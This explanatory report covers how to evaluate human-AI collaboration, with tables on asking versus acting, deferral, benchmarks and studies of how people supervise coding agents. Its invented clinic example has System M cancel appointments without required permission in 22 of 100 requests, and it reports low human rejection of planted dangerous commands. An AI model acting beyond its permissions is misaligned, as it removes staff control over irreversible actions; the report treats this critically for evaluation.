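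The right choice can also change from moment to moment. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and that a missed chance to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry. LookOut waited longer before offering help with long messages because users took longer to read them. Users could set the payoffs or the two thresholds themselves.

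Horvitz reported no trial of whether LookOut saved people time, but evaluators can test whether the p used in the rule matches how often users want the action. If a system puts p at 0.8 and users want the action only 60% of the time, it will act when it should have asked. With the values in the first table, acting averages 0.20 per case, while asking would average 0.28.

### What to record

In the Barrett's trial, each judgment had one initial decision, one piece of advice and one final decision. With a mixed-initiative system, there may be no initial decision. For example, a programmer who asks an AI agent to write a function seldom writes a version alone first. Each move also changes the next one. A question from the AI may remind the person of a fact that changes the AI's plan, and the new plan changes what the person checks. Some moves, such as deleting a file, take effect before anyone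 has decided whether to accept the result.

Evaluators should therefore record the whole exchange and count particular events in it.

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Needed questions not asked | Moments when the person's answer would probably have improved the AI's next step by more than the interruption cost |
| Needless questions | Questions whose answer the AI already had or could not have used |
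| Actions without due permission | Actions that needed approval under a rule written before the test, and did not get it |
| Right and wrong handovers | A handover is right if the one who receives the step is likely to do it better, or is the only one allowed to do it |
| Corrections by the person | Times the person undid, changed or redirected the AI's work |
| Steps to recover | Actions between noticing an error and getting the task back on course |
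| Final quality and time | The result and the time it took, with later repairs included |

The first two measures depend on judgment, so two people should label a sample of the exchanges separately, without knowing which system produced them. They should judge each question by what the AI could have known at the time.

Suppose a clinic clerk asks an AI agent to move a patient's scan to next week, but forgets to mention that the patient has an operation next Thursday and needs the scan before then. The clinic's rules require the agent to get permission before it cancels an appointment. Here is how two invented systems, M and N, might handle the request.

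| Step | System M | System N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancels the current appointment without permission | Asks whether the scan has to happen by a certain date, and learns about the operation |
| 2 | Books a scan for Friday | Finds a free slot on Wednesday |
| 3 | Hears from the clerk that Friday is too late | Asks whether to send the patient the usual text message |
| 4 | Searches again and finds a free slot on Wednesday | Asks permission to cancel the current appointment, and gets it |
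| 5 | Replaces Friday with Wednesday | Cancels the appointment and books Wednesday |

Both M and N end with the right appointment. M failed to ask a needed question, acted once without permission, and took two steps to recover after the clerk corrected it. N asked one needless question, about the text message. Over 100 such requests, the totals might be as follows.

| | System M | System N |
|---|---|---|
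| Right appointment in the end | 94 | 94 |
| Needed questions not asked, out of 40 | 30 | 4 |
| Needless questions | 5 | 70 |
| Cancellations without permission | 22 | 0 |
| Right handovers to the clerk | 3 | 9 |
| Wrong handovers to the clerk | 1 | 6 |
| Requests the clerk had to correct | 28 | 5 |
| Average steps to recover | 4 | 2 |
| Clerk's minutes per request | 3.2 | 3.6 |

M is the better choice on accuracy and time alone, but its accuracy depends heavily on an attentive clerk. If the clerk caught only half of the errors in the corrected requests, M would get 80 appointments right and N about 91. N's weakness is that a clerk who has to answer 70 pointless questions may stop reading them.

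### Handing cases to a person

The theory of handovers is most developed for single predictions, where it is called learning to defer. Researchers usually use cases with known answers to train the rule for deferring to an expert, then add up the errors and the cost of consulting experts.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested a method for choosing which expert to consult when classifying small pictures. The researchers built three "experts" from labels that people had previously given the pictures, and added errors so that each expert was reliable on only some categories. They compared their method with a simple rule that consulted an expert at random whenever the model's confidence was below 50%. The experts their method consulted were right much more often, so it had learned which experts were reliable on which categories.

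*One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) lists typical constraints of research on learning to defer, including that experts' answers are computed in advance, their behaviour never changes and they can't interact with the system. Real experts are harder to model. A radiologist who receives only the hardest scans, for example, may get tired, slow down or start to assume that every scan shows an abnormality.

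Experts also have limited time. If a system passes 30 cases an hour to an expert who can handle 20, the queue grows by ten every hour. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with this limit and with a less obvious problem. The system gets human feedback only on the cases it defers, so confident mistakes in the cases it keeps may go undetected. Evaluators can check for these by having people review a small random sample of the kept cases.

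Even an ideal deferral rule can waste information. In an example adapted from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), a patient has one of four equally common conditions. The AI sees the patient's vital signs, which narrow the possibilities to two. The physician hears the patient's history, which also narrows them to two. The two sources together identify the condition, but the AI or the physician alone has to guess and is right half the time.

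Suppose the physician always guesses the condition that goes with normal vital signs. The best deferral rule sends every patient with normal vital signs to the physician, who diagnoses them all correctly, and lets the AI guess for the rest. That gives 75% accuracy, but if the physician told the AI what the patient had said, they would reach 100%. Testing deferral alone would not reveal this gap of 25 percentage points.

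### Models that guess

A model can hand a question over to a person at the right moment only if it can detect when it is likely to answer wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests this with factual questions that models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

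Even the best models often have to either guess or decline to answer. In results from September 2026, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, got 67% of the questions right and either answered the rest wrongly or declined.

A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model useful, though. In the same results, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate of all, 1%, in the very small model MiniCPM5-1B. A model that declined every question would score 0%. Buyers should therefore look at accuracy as well, and calculate

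wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

Suppose one model has an accuracy of 65% and a hallucination rate of 50%, and another has 55% and 4%. Out of 100 questions, the first gives 17.5 wrong answers and declines 17.5, while the second gives 1.8 wrong answers and declines 43.2. In Sayin and colleagues' scoring, where a declined question scores zero, the first model is better only if the harm of a wrong answer is less than 0.64 times the benefit of a right one. But the second model sends people more than twice as many questions, which matters if they don't have time to answer them.

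The test covers only factual knowledge, so it doesn't show whether a model will ask about an ambiguous instruction. It also doesn't show how many of the declined questions the model would have got right.

### Benchmarks with many turns

Most benchmarks for AI agents give the agent a single instruction and check the result. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) has a person and an agent work in a shared space, such as a text editor, where either can act or send a message at any time. Earlier benchmarks that let both sides act, such as CowPilot for web browsing, made the person and agent take turns.

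The tasks were to plan a trip, write the related-work section of a research paper, and analyse a table of data. In the simulated version, a language model played the user and had information that the agent lacked, such as the traveller's preferences. Each team had 30 steps to finish. The next table compares agents working alone with agents that could talk to the simulated user and had an extra planning step to decide whether to act, message the user or wait. Shao and colleagues scored only finished trip plans, from 0 to 1, so the last two columns show the scores if unfinished plans count as zero.

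| Model | Finished plans, alone | Finished plans, with user | All plans, alone | All plans, with user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Working with a user improved the finished plans for every model. When the scores also included unfinished plans, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained much, because the other models and their users more often ran out of steps. All four models are from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but any test with a step limit still requires a choice about whether to count unfinished work.

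In the version with real users, 99 people took part in 150 sessions with an agent based on GPT-4o, and every team finished because people kept the work moving. Users preferred the joint result to the one the agent produced alone in 86% of trip plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of research summaries. The agent working alone had only the original request, so part of this advantage came from what users later told the agent they worked with. Nobody did the tasks without AI, so the results can't show complementary performance.

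Shao and colleagues also measured how evenly the two sides shared the initiative. They counted the messages in which each side directed the work or established a shared understanding, and calculated

initiative entropy = −p₁ log₂ p₁ − p₂ log₂ p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of those messages. An even split scores 1, a split of 70 to 30 scores 0.88, and complete control by one side scores 0. The formula can't distinguish a person who leads from an agent that leads. A higher score also isn't always better. Trip planning scored 0.88 and data analysis 0.74, but users were more satisfied with data analysis (4.06 out of 5, against 3.78), where the agent did most of the work and people mainly suggested new questions.

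The recorded exchanges were more informative, showing that communication failed in some way in 65% of real sessions, for example when the agent didn't report that it had finished. In 40% of real sessions, the agent lost track of the situation, such as by repeating a question the user had already answered. The simulated sessions had a similar pattern of errors, although simulated users are a poor guide to how often people will follow bad advice.

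In a further comparison of two tasks, 20 professionals per task tried the same agent with and without enforced turns. In both tasks, 70% preferred to work without them. A benchmark that enforces turns therefore removes something users value and can't measure how well an agent handles interruptions.

### How people supervise agents at work

*AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 recent works on AI decision support and noted that studies often cover only one session. Records from coding agents, which write and run software for programmers, cover months.

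Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses usage records from the company's own agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong.

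The agent also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About a third of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches. Horvitz's rule would recommend asking more often on complex tasks if the agent were less sure of the user's wishes on them. However, Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed, and the published counts don't separate these from useful ones.

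Approvals in a log are even harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Approving 97% could be sensible if nearly all the actions were harmless. To see whether people would reject a harmful one, the company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

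The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the figures to promote an automatic check that replaces most requests for approval. Still, planting a dangerous request is a good test, and any organisation that relies on human approval could copy it. The decline over a session also raises the concern that people using systems like N may get into the habit of saying yes.

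In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. An agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the code, so reviewing the code won't catch such actions. The sample was not representative and the developers reported their own habits, but evaluators should still measure how carefully people review code separately from how carefully they approve actions.

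Fewer, better-timed requests might help. In a survey in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents wanted the agent to check in at key milestones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites research in which users preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the final result, because one early error can force them to start again. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin supervising when they configure the agent and plan the work, so a log that starts with the agent's first action will miss much of their supervision.

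### Who caused the result

Suppose the clerk had not noticed M's mistake, and the patient had missed the scan they needed before the operation. The clerk forgot to mention the operation and M didn't ask about it, so either could have prevented the error. If we blame each for everything they could have prevented, both are 100% responsible. Fragiadakis, Diou and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* that separating individual and joint contributions is one of the main difficulties in this field. They propose a framework for choosing metrics, but had not yet tried it in practice when the paper was published.

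One way to evaluate these systems is to count how many decisions the person and the AI each made. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to do this for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. These percentages don't measure how much credit each deserves, because one choice of goal can matter more than 50 choices about files, and the person may have picked the goal from a list that the agent wrote.

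The same study shows that each side's contribution can easily affect how the other's is measured. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of those with novice users ended in a verified success, compared with 15% of those with experts. This suggests that experts are better at rescuing a session, but the model rated expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way around. A user could therefore be rated as more expert because the agent made obvious mistakes that the user could correct.

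Evaluators can learn more from experiments. When AI supports a human process, Natarajan and colleagues consider it essential to remove parts of the system and see what changes. For example, an evaluator could switch off N's questions for a random half of requests, or let N ask questions but not book anything.

How much the person or the AI appears to contribute depends on which is counted first. Suppose a person alone completes 60 of 100 tasks, the AI alone 70, and the two together 90. Adding the AI to the person gains 30 tasks, while adding the person to the AI gains 20. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages what each side adds when counted first and when counted second. This credits the AI with (70 + 30)/2 = 50 tasks and the person with (60 + 20)/2 = 40, which add up to the 90 they complete together.

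That division is only a convention, and few practical decisions need it. A clinic deciding whether to buy the AI should look at the 30, and one deciding whether to keep a person involved should look at the 20.

To study a single failure, an evaluator can restart the exchange from a saved point and change one action. Suppose an AI system booked the wrong day after failing to ask a clerk about dates, and the clerk also made a mistake. If the system usually books the right day when the exchange is rerun with that question added, the missing question is worth fixing despite the clerk's mistake. The software can be reset to its earlier state, but the clerk will remember what happened, so each repetition needs a new person.

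### Judging the result or the process

The best reason to judge results is that people can look careful without being effective. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks missed. Although the programmers had been told that these checks covered only basic functions, they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

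Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Most signs of activity, such as typing speed and mouse movements, made none either, so they would have been poor measures of careful supervision. Programmers who fixed the defect did spend nearly twice as long on the task (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but some of that time may have gone into the repair. They also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading.

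Examining the process matters most when a bad result is rare. If an agent does something disastrous in one task out of 1,000, a test with 200 tasks has an 82% chance of showing no disasters. The same test would easily reveal that the agent cancels appointments without permission in 22% of tasks. Evaluators can also use the process to see when supervision weakens. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the defect. The samples are small, but an overall success rate would have hidden the difference. When a decision has no settled right answer, the process may be all an evaluator can judge.

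A process measure should normally count only if it predicts results. Needless questions, for example, matter because they waste time and wear down attention, and an evaluator can estimate that harm. Acting without permission should count even when the result is good. If the clinic has decided that only its staff may cancel appointments, M breaks that rule 22 times in 100 requests, even when the patient ends up with the right appointment.

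The clinic could reasonably reject M for that reason alone, or ask its developer to add a permission request before each cancellation. Because the testers caught so few dangerous commands, the clinic should reserve such requests for actions that are hard to undo, and occasionally include a deliberately wrong request to check that the clerks still read them.
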